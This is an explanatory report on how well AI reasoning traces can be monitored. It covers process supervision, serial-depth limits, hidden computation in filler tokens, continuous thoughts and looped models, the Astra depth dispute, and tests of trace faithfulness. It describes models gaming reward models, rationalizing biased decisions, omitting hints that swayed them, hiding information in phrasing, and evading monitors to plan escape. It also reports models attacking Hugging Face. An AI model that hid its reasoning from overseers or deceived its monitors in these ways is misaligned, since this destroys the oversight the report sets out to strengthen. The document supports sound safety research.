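If the reward model rates the four steps of a solution 0.99, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.95, the solution's score is the product of those ratings, about 0.37. The score would be about 0.89 if the third step were rated 0.97. One doubtful step is therefore enough to give a solution a low score, whatever its final answer.

For each of 500 test problems, a separate model wrote 1,860 solutions, and the process-supervised reward model picked the one it scored highest. The chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, which may explain part of the gap, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same data for both.

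OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* presented its result as good news for safety, since the more readable method was also the more accurate one. But OpenAI used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions. It did not train the model that wrote the solutions to earn higher rewards, so the experiment does not show what that model would have learned to do under such training.

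### Why DeepSeek scored the answer

DeepSeek, by contrast, gave R1-Zero no reward for its steps. The company had tried process reward models and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts for three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, the correctness of a step is hard to judge, because labelling by other models was not reliable enough and labelling by people would not scale. Third, once a learned model assigns the rewards, the system in training will learn to exploit that model's mistakes, so developers have to keep retraining it. DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, much as OpenAI had used them.

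The last of these reasons is a problem for Ought's safety argument, which was that systems would game measures of outcomes. A learned judge of steps is also a measure, so systems can game it too, and in mathematics it is easier to fool than a rule that compares the answer with the correct one. Supervising the process avoids gaming only if the supervisor is hard to fool. A careful person who reads every step would be hard to fool, but is far too slow for training on this scale.

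A judge that penalizes every wrong step in a long trace would discourage the backtracking that R1-Zero learned, even though such a step may help a model find the solution.

### Valid steps and the steps a model used

A process reward model scores the text of a solution, so two models that write the same solution receive the same score, however they arrived at it. Suppose one model has memorized the answer to a competition problem, 204, and writes a flawless derivation that ends with it. The other works the answer out, using each written line to get to the next. Every step is valid in both cases, so training does not favor the model that relied on its written steps.

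OpenAI argued that process supervision "directly rewards the model for following an aligned chain-of-thought", but strictly speaking it rewards the model for writing one, even when the hidden reason is something people would object to. The hiring model in the first section rejected an applicant because of a name but cited a gap in employment. A judge of steps would probably approve, since a gap in employment is a respectable reason, and further training could make the excuses better without changing the decisions. A model that mentioned the name would lose points and might learn to leave it out.

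Step-level feedback can help someone check an argument even if the written steps don't reflect the model's actual reasoning. A proof is valid or invalid regardless of how its author thought of it, so a user who needs a correct proof can ignore any mismatch. The mismatch matters when the user wants to predict what the model will do next time, because that depends on the real reasons for its choice.

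Ought's method uses smaller steps, which limit hidden reasoning without eliminating it. In the placebo program, a call that sees only one paragraph can't base its answer on another, whatever it writes. But it can still draw on anything the model remembers from training, possibly including the trial itself, and nobody can read what happens inside the call.

### What would count as success

The experiments at DeepMind and OpenAI measured right answers and correct steps. By that standard, a reasoning model that solves hard mathematics problems, writes its working in plain English and almost never makes a step that an expert would mark wrong would be a success.

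Ought would classify a reasoning model by how its developers had trained it. If they had adjusted the whole model towards right answers, it would be outcome-based even if it set out its steps clearly. Ought accepted a little outcome-based training, and thought that humanity would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transformed the world. Reasoning models trained like R1-Zero have roughly the opposite mix, with mostly outcome-based training.

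Conjecture hoped to replace the risk that an AI system pursues goals of its own with the more familiar risk that a person misuses it. This requires knowing the system's limits in advance, and even flawless reasoning steps on mathematics problems do not show whether the same model could also break into a computer network.

By Lanham's standard, the model would pass if its trace contained the reasoning that decided its answers, a monitor could reliably spot deception in the trace, and developers gave up little performance to have such a trace. Unlike Ought's standard, this one does not depend on how developers trained the model, so a model trained only on right answers could in principle meet it. Researchers can test by experiment whether a model does.

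## Why hard problems push reasoning into text, and designs that avoid it

A trace is more likely to contain the reasoning behind an answer if the model couldn't have reached that answer without the trace. The number of sequential steps a model can perform in a single forward pass largely determines how much it can work out without writing anything down.

### The limit on steps in sequence

Each layer needs the output of the layer below, so a model with L layers performs at most L layer-steps in sequence per forward pass. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and each layer can use only the lower layers' outputs for the current and earlier tokens.

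Written tokens get around this limit because the model feeds each one back in at the bottom layer. A model with L layers that writes T tokens and reads them back can perform up to about L × T layer-steps in sequence. With 100 layers, a model gets 100 steps if it answers at once, and about 100,000 if it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. It reaches the higher number only if each token carries information that the next step needs.

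Some large tasks need few steps in sequence. To add 1,000 numbers, a network can add them in pairs, then add the 500 results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. In repeated squaring, each result depends on the one before. For example, starting with 3 and repeatedly squaring, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11 each time, gives 9, 4, 5 and 3. For suitably chosen large numbers, cryptographers assume that there is no shortcut to the thousandth result. Extra computing power helps with the addition because many additions can happen at once, but it does little to speed up the squaring.

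### What Li and colleagues proved

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) formalized and proved this intuition for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They compared transformers with circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

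They proved that without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These circuits cannot tell whether a sufficiently long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, so the transformer can't either, though it may succeed on short strings.

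With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. In the proof, each token records the output of one gate, which the model computes by looking up the gate's inputs and applying the gate. Suppose a circuit reverses its first input with a NOT gate, then combines the result with its second input in an AND gate. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate, reads it back, and writes 1 for the AND gate. The model only has to compute one gate per forward pass, however deep the circuit is.

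Written steps take a model beyond the fixed-depth limit only if their number grows fast enough with the input's length. If it grows only logarithmically, there are few enough possible traces for a shallow circuit to check them all at once. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1, for example, allow only 1,024 traces. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise found that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a number proportional to the input's length adds real power on sequential problems.

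The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays fixed while the problems grow, and that the model stores every number with a fixed number of bits and rounds after each operation. If the precision can grow with the input, the advantage of written steps depends on a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe but nobody had proved when the paper came out. The theorem also allows a different network for each input length, and it shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. A developer therefore can't use it to determine whether a particular 100-layer model needs to write anything down to plan a particular cyberattack.

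Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. In one, the model had to work out where five objects ended up after a series of shuffles. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing among five positions. With written steps, even models with few layers could do the task.

There is good evidence that reading their written steps back gave the models computation they otherwise lacked. To check whether the steps simply gave the models more to learn from, the researchers trained other models to predict the same partial results without reading them back. These models did better than models trained only on the final answers. On the three tasks thought to be inherently sequential, however, they did much worse than models that could read their steps back, especially when the models had few layers.

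### Two reasons to expect plans in the trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and others, bases a safety argument on this limit. If a task takes enough steps in sequence, the model has to use its trace as working memory. People can usually understand the trace because the model learned to write from human text. The most severe harms, such as a model copying itself out of a company's computers unnoticed, probably require long planning, so a monitor that reads the trace should have a chance to catch the plan.

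The argument can fail in several ways. Its proponents acknowledge that some dangerous actions may take little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. For example, a model already authorized to approve payments might need only one word to approve a fraudulent one. A model could also write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations. And if models become able to do more in each forward pass, fewer tasks will require a trace.

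Their other reason for optimism is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. Models that cheat or follow a malicious instruction often write that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor can use this habit, but a clean trace is then weak evidence of good behaviour, since the model could have misbehaved without writing about it. A model might also drop the habit if it learned that someone was reading. The authors did not know how many of the successes of monitoring so far came from necessity and how many from habit, which matters a lot for how long those successes will last.

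Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew a related distinction in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) between traces that are part of the computation that produces the answer and traces that rationalize an answer the model has already reached internally. A hiring model that rejects an applicant because of a name could decide in one forward pass and then write a respectable reason. A model that needs hundreds of dependent steps to reach an answer has nothing to rationalize until it has completed those steps. Emmons and colleagues argued that earlier examples of unfaithful traces came from tasks that models could do without a trace, and that traces become monitorable when they are necessary.

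In October 2026, however, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues found that models can omit important influences on an answer from a trace even when they needed the trace to reach that answer (*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*).

### Needed text that nobody can read

A model can also depend on the text it writes even when that text contains nothing a monitor could interpret. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to write a row of dots before answering. One task was to determine whether any three items in a list added up to zero. With the dots, the models learned to solve cases that they could not solve when they answered immediately.

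Each dot helped by giving the network another position at which to compute. Different positions could check different combinations of numbers at the same time, and the last position could collect the results. The dots don't raise the limit on sequential steps, because they are the same whatever the model has worked out and so carry nothing back to the bottom layer. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 dots still has only 100 sequential layer-steps, though it can do more work in parallel at each one.

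This also helps explain why dots didn't help in the 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues. Their models had never learned to use dots, and Pfau and colleagues found that models learned to do so only with training data designed for the purpose. The later result shows that models could be trained to do hidden computation while producing meaningless text, but it does not suggest that ordinary models were already doing so.

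If the reasoning really is sequential, the tokens have to carry information, but not necessarily in a language people know. In the theorem's construction, the trace is a string of 0s and 1s that a reader can't interpret without the circuit diagram. The limit on serial steps explains why a model has to write something. People can read what it writes because the model first learned to predict human text, and later training could weaken this connection.

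### Measuring hidden depth

Layers are a crude unit for comparing designs, since one layer can do much more than another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed counting elementary operations instead. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations it can perform between one readable point and the next. If a model can do the same computation in more than one way, the measure uses the shallowest reasonable one.

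Multiplying two numbers adds 1 to the depth. Summing n numbers adds about log₂ n, because the network can add them in pairs. The researchers' example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each and one output. The first layer multiplies and then applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, sums four numbers and applies the function, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The output multiplies and sums four numbers, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

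For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 27 billion parameters, they calculated an upper limit of

depth = 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20, so a long prompt gives the model a lot more to work with but hardly any more steps in sequence.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested testing whether people can use a given point in the computation to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or asking what training pushed the model to put at that point. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a more specific version of the second approach in November 2026. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts written tokens as readable if the model first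 learned them by imitating material people can understand, and if its developers have not since added new kinds of output or converted the tokens into a code for something else.

A developer can calculate this measure before training a model, but it doesn't account for whether the text stays readable in practice. If reinforcement learning turns the trace into gibberish, the calculated depth stays the same. It measures how much a model could do between tokens, so it has to be combined with some check on the tokens themselves.

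For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token and S is the length of the text in tokens, with the logarithms rounded up. For a model with 100 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. No openly available model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000, and depth had grown slowly in recent years. Developers had instead got more steps in sequence by having models write longer traces, which at least leaves people something to read.

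Two kinds of design would change this. The table applies the same formula to the 100-layer example.

| Design | Layer-steps in sequence without readable text | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100 | 8,600 |
| The same layers run three times per token | 300 | 25,800 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts before the answer | 100,000 | 8.6 million |

### Continuous thoughts

An ordinary model sends only the chosen token from its top layer back to its bottom layer. In late 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed a method called Coconut, which skips choosing a token and feeds the top layer's numbers straight back into the bottom layer as the next input. The model repeats this for several "continuous thoughts" and then answers in words.

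Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys about 17 bits of information, while a continuous thought made of 8,192 16-bit numbers has room for about 131,000 bits, though a model won't use all of it. A continuous thought can also keep several possibilities open, where a token commits the model to one. In the original experiments with a small model, Coconut did better than written reasoning on a logic task that required searching through many paths, but worse on grade-school mathematics.

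Continuous thoughts make a model much harder to monitor, because each one lengthens the chain of hidden steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat these thoughts as unreadable but acknowledge that researchers may be able to translate some of them into words. Training makes such translation harder to rely on. In an ordinary model, choosing a token interrupts the calculation used to adjust each layer's weights. With continuous thoughts, this calculation can run back through the thoughts, so training can make them more useful to the next pass, whether or not they still correspond to anything a person would recognize.

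A model could also write an ordinary-looking trace while doing its reasoning outside the text. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a 2026 design called the full-bandwidth transformer, which passes hidden numbers from one step to the next alongside the text. Its depth is high even though it writes words, because a long computation can run entirely through the hidden numbers. A trace alone is therefore not much reassurance about an unfamiliar design.

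### Recurrent depth

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an influential example, Huginn, in 2025. It has two layers before the loop, four in the loop and two after it. With r loops, its effective number of layers is

2 + 4r + 2

The model has eight layers with one loop, 132 with 32 loops (the average in training), and 260 with 64. The developer can change the number of loops, r, after training, unlike the number of layers in an ordinary model.

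Looping lets a model do more computation without more parameters, so it needs less memory than a deeper model. A looped model can also use less memory than one that must keep a long reasoning trace available. It can learn from ordinary text, without examples of written reasoning. Some versions stop early on easy tokens and loop more on hard ones.

Whether looping saves computing power depends on what the looped model is compared with. Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, describes Nanbeige 4.2, an openly available model with 3 billion parameters that runs the same 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. This takes almost twice as much computation as running them once, without making the model larger. Its developers found that two passes kept about 75% of the training efficiency of a standard design, and that further passes slowed training a great deal for barely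 any gain. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. These reductions are relative to a standard model of equal performance, which may be considerably larger.

Published models have not moved steadily towards more loops. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, Huginn's average of 32 loops is still the highest among models of its size or larger. The later model Ouro uses four, and Loopie, which at 20 billion parameters is the largest published looped model, uses two. In another group's experiments, simple looped models got worse at between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. This survey deserves some caution because the post's author had an AI model compile it and had not read most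 of the papers, but it agrees with Nanbeige's experience. Small numbers of loops currently seem to give the best return, at least in models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

A model that loops a small number of times is not very different from a deeper ordinary model. Running 32 layers twice gives 64 layer-steps, as many as running 64 layers once. A looped model can still write a trace, because the loops run before each token. The concern is that it may need to write down less of its reasoning, and that its developer can easily increase the number of loops.

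### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* turned this into a public dispute. It described a technique that improved the model's performance but meant it would reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had identified the technique as recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

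The timing made this worse for OpenAI. In July, several of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Investigators used the models' traces to work out what happened, and OpenAI responded to the incident by promising to monitor traces more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was right, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

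OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm and said OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring traces. According to Kahn, other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki also said the ability to monitor traces was fragile and getting worse, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

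If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from being a model that reasons in thousands of continuous thoughts, and it would still have to write down most of a long chain of reasoning. But several questions about the figure remain open.

Greenblatt pointed out that it was consistent with a "dial" set to few loops, which OpenAI could later turn up with little or no further training. He wanted to know whether deeper settings were readily available and made the model more capable, and whether the new design would make it natural to add much more depth in future models. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. Its author found the factor of two reassuring and saw no reason to worry more about a looped model than about an ordinary one with the same maximum depth. But looped models worried the author more overall, because a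 developer can train one cheaply with few loops and then run it with more.

Researchers also disagreed about how much depth is too much. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had earlier suggested that an AI relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in sequence without passing through words. He estimated that a forward pass of GPT-3 takes 400 such operations, so a model could loop 250 times and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute considered this kind of limit far too generous. Experts on circuits had told him that a limit on depth has to be very low to rule out much, and that one in the hundreds is close to meaningless.

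Irving's objection is a serious obstacle to certifying a model by its depth alone. The circuit theorem shows that fixed depth eventually becomes a constraint as problems grow, but a dangerous plan may be a fairly small problem. A model might only need to work out how to fake the record of a tool it has used, and then do the rest of its reasoning where the monitor won't see it. The forum post's author guessed that twice GPT-4's depth would not be enough to devise a robust way of doing this, but 10 or 20 times might be.

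Limiting the loops per token also does not always limit the computation over a whole trace. To save memory, some looped designs let the first loops on a new token read what the last loops produced for earlier tokens. Information can then return to the start of the loop without passing through a word, so the hidden chain can keep growing as the text gets longer, whatever the words are. Pachocki did not specify in his statement whether OpenAI had measured depth for one token or for a whole trace.

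Many critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Competitors have reasons to follow. Looping can lower costs, and Kahn notes that hiding part of the reasoning makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on it.

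Raschka thought the reaction was overblown. Looping adds hidden computation before each token, but so do extra ordinary layers, and nobody treats every larger model as a threat to monitoring. In a longer article, which the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) translated, he argued that Astra's traces may be shorter simply because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes that it has to correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet people had not concluded that Sol was harder to interpret.

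This is a good reason not to blame looping for every short trace, but it does little to reassure someone who needs to monitor the model. A monitor can't read reasoning that the model no longer has to write down, whether the cause is looping, extra layers or better training. The length of a trace is also a poor guide to how much the monitor has lost, because leaving out a false start in a calculation matters much less than leaving out the sentence that reveals a plan.

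In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's traces were substantially less monitorable than those of its earlier models. In November, Sheffield and colleagues, including Greenblatt, still considered the cause unclear, but thought greater depth could be a significant part of it. They pointed out that GPT-4 may be a misleading baseline, because OpenAI's later models may have been somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced and still satisfy Pachocki's statement. The depth of ordinary transformers has grown so slowly that even a doubling equals years of growth. OpenAI had said that it would share more about Astra's architecture, but the public evidence in November still did not settle how many loops the model used. Outside researchers had meanwhile begun to measure its no-CoT capability directly, which doesn't require knowing the design.

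## Testing whether a trace reflects what decided the answer

Even a trace that the model needed to produce its answer can leave out an important influence on that answer, so researchers have to test whether a trace is faithful rather than rely on reading it closely.

Close reading sometimes exposes a mismatch between a trace and what decided the answer. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 16 cm, then adds 13 to the other two sides and gets the correct answer, 30. The 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written steps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate silent corrections that other researchers had found in models' mathematical reasoning. But the absence of such slips is weak evidence that a trace is faithful, because a good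 rationalization is also consistent. How convincing an explanation seems is also an unreliable guide. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites an experiment in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but their ratings did not correlate with whether the explanations helped them predict what the model would do.

Researchers can look in a model's activations for the real reasons behind an answer, but this is laborious. The tests in this section need much less access to the model. Researchers change the question or the trace and check what happens to the answer.

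### Three ways a trace can mislead

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers three ways a trace could fail to reflect the model's reasoning.

The most familiar way a trace can fail to reflect what decided the answer is post-hoc rationalization, in which a model reaches an answer first and then writes an argument for it, as the model that screened job applications did.

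A trace can also accompany a computation without describing it. Models trained to use rows of dots perform computation that the dots don't describe, and a model might also perform computation that its sentences don't describe, even if they look like an explanation.

Finally, a trace can carry hidden information. The model might encode a partial result in its punctuation or choice of synonyms and use it later, while a person reading the trace sees only an ordinary argument.

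| Failure | Test | Result that suggests the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc rationalization | Add a cue to the question | The answer follows the cue, but the trace gives other reasons |
| Post-hoc rationalization | Cut the trace short or insert a mistake | The answer stays the same |
| Computation the text doesn't describe | Replace the trace with meaningless filler | Accuracy stays as high as with the real trace |
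| Hidden meaning | Have another model reword the trace | Accuracy falls |

Passing a test makes it less likely that a trace is unfaithful in one particular way, but doesn't establish that the trace is faithful. Lanham and colleagues pointed out that traces may be unfaithful in ways nobody has thought of, and that it is hard to say how much weight each test deserves without independent knowledge of the model's reasoning.

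### Adding a cue to the question

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced cue tests for chains of thought in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on the next question, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the ordering and instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

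In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in only 25% of traces and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left the hint out were longer on average, so a long trace can still omit what influenced the answer. Ordinary chat models may do much worse. Barez and colleagues cite a separate study in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 mentioned them 7% of the time.

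Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 exam questions. The procedure was as follows:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Have another model judge whether the trace relied on the hint, since a passing mention is not enough.

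This left 10,276 traces, of which 69.7% acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of hint.

| What the hint tells the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
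| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds more widely, traces would be more useful for detecting cheating than for finding out whether a model defers to authority.

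These percentages depend on how they were measured and are not fixed properties of a model. Young measured 74.8% for R1, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge probably applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed between the studies. On identical traces, Young's main judge gave a rate of 53.9% for the professor hint, while a method that first searched for keywords gave 97.3%. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor's opinion, but the main judge had to decide whether the model had relied on it.

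This distinction is hard to apply. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan et al. (2026) gave models medical questions along with the supposed opinion of most colleagues. In one trace, the model wrote that the colleagues "correctly identify" the condition. This mentions the cue, but presents the colleagues as agreeing with a conclusion the model supposedly reached by itself.

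People who read only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question more than once, so some answers that match a cue would have matched it without the cue. Traces that don't mention the cue are accurate in those cases, but a simple count includes them as unfaithful.

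Lewis-Lim and colleagues use a correction from earlier work by Melody Guan and colleagues. Let p₁ be how often the model gives the cued answer when the cue is present, and p₀ how often it gives the same answer without it. The share of cued answers that the cue caused is at least

s = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If a is the share of cued answers whose traces acknowledge the cue, the corrected rate is a / s, capped at 1.

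Suppose a model answers a question 100 times with a cue that points to option C, and chooses C 40 times. Without the cue, it chooses C in 10 of 100 attempts. Then s is (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75, so the cue caused about 30 of the 40 answers, and the model would have chosen C anyway in the other 10. If 24 of the 40 traces acknowledge the cue, the raw rate is 60%, but the corrected rate is 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%, or 24 out of 30.

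The correction may overstate the rate, because it assumes that all 24 acknowledgements came from the 30 answers that the cue caused. If 6 of them came from the other 10 answers, only 18 of the 30 had an acknowledgement in their traces, and the true rate is 60% after all.

Young's rates don't include a correction of this kind. Discarding questions on which the model already gave the hinted answer removes some coincidences, but a model without a stable answer can still switch to the hinted one by chance. Young used the least random setting available, which probably reduces such cases.

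### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

Cue tests examine an influence that researchers planted. Perturbation tests alter the trace and leave the question unchanged, so researchers can study ordinary questions where nobody knows what the hidden influence might be.

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 traces for each question, typically about four sentences long. In the truncation test, they made the model answer after seeing none of the trace, then after one sentence, then two, and so on. If the answer is the same from the start, the later sentences probably didn't decide it.

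In another test, a second model inserted a mistake into the reasoning trace and the original model continued from there. One algebra question asked what percentage of a population had at least four televisions, given that 30% owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The original model first multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. After the second model changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The correct answer was still available, so the model was evidently following the written calculation.

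The researchers plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the trace it had seen, and used the area above the curve as a score. A score of 0 means the missing or altered text never changed the answer. Higher scores mean the answer depended more on the text.

| Task | Score, trace cut short | Score, mistake added | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
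| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on the easy science questions. A trace can also influence the answer without improving it. On the logic questions, the trace barely changed accuracy, but the model relied on it more than it did on any other task except algebra.

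Lanham and colleagues found no sign of the other two failures. When they replaced the trace with dots, up to the length of the longest real trace, accuracy didn't rise on any task and fell slightly on some. When another model reworded the trace without seeing the question, accuracy stayed almost the same. That model reworded only the beginning, and the original model wrote the rest, because the last sentence of a trace usually reveals the answer.

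These results are reassuring for that model in 2023, but they may not apply to later models, since training could introduce either failure. Rewording also detects only information hidden in the phrasing. A good paraphrase would preserve a code that depended on which facts the model mentioned, so paraphrasing is limited as a safeguard as well as a test.

### Model size and the trouble with unchanged answers

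Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes by how often the answer changed when they removed the trace. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks. On addition problems, whose difficulty the researchers could control, models relied less on the trace when they were larger or the sums were easier. The researchers suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might be better off with a less capable model.

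This advice depends on the doubtful assumption that an unchanged answer is a sign of unfaithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the measurement on other model families. After an adjustment, the score followed accuracy so closely that the paper describes it as too reductive a measure of faithfulness.

On the easy science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with a trace and 96% without one, so it must have been right both ways on at least 92% of them. Removing the trace could therefore change the answer on at most 8% of the questions, whatever the trace contained. A low score on such a task mostly reflects how easy the questions were.

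A trace can be accurate even if the model didn't need it to reach the answer. A model asked for the square root of 144 may both remember the answer and use the fact that 12 × 12 = 144. Barez and colleagues note that deleting the multiplication step from the trace doesn't change the answer, because another route within the network can take over. The step had little effect on the answer, but it may well describe something the model computed. Lanham and colleagues also wrote that post-hoc reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful.

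A changed answer can mislead as well. A trace with a missing or altered sentence may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model may change its answer because the text is strange. Researchers don't yet have a good way to distinguish this from a real dependence on the edited sentence.

### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the usual reading of cue tests. A network carries out many operations at once, and any short verbal account must omit most of them. In their view, a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete without being false.

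They first reproduced the pessimistic result. In three small models, at least 80% of the traces written under an effective hint didn't acknowledge it. They then replaced these supposedly unfaithful traces with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. So the models were still using traces that left out the hint.

A further experiment measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the trace. The researchers took the original question without the hint and compared the effect of two traces, one written with the hint present and one without:

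indirect effect = p(hinted answer | plain question, trace written with hint) − p(hinted answer | plain question, trace written without hint)

If the hinted answer has a probability of 10% after the ordinary trace and 35% after the other trace, changing the trace alone raises the probability by 25 percentage points. With the professor hint, this effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. This is good evidence that the traces influenced the answers.

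Evidence that the written steps determined the answer is weaker evidence that they were honest. In a hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, someone adds the false statement that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 to the triangle problem. The model copies the sum into its last step without mentioning that it came from the prompt, and answers 32. The written step does determine the answer, but a reader would conclude that the model is bad at addition, when the real problem is that it relies on whatever is in the prompt.

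Zaman and Srivastava also tried giving the models more chances. For each question they sampled many traces and calculated the probability that at least one of k traces would acknowledge the hint. If c of n sampled traces do so, this is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With 16 traces and the professor hint, one model reached almost 90%. They took this as a sign that the model could report the influence and often left it out to save space. For hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, the small models hardly improved with more samples, which fits real unfaithfulness better.

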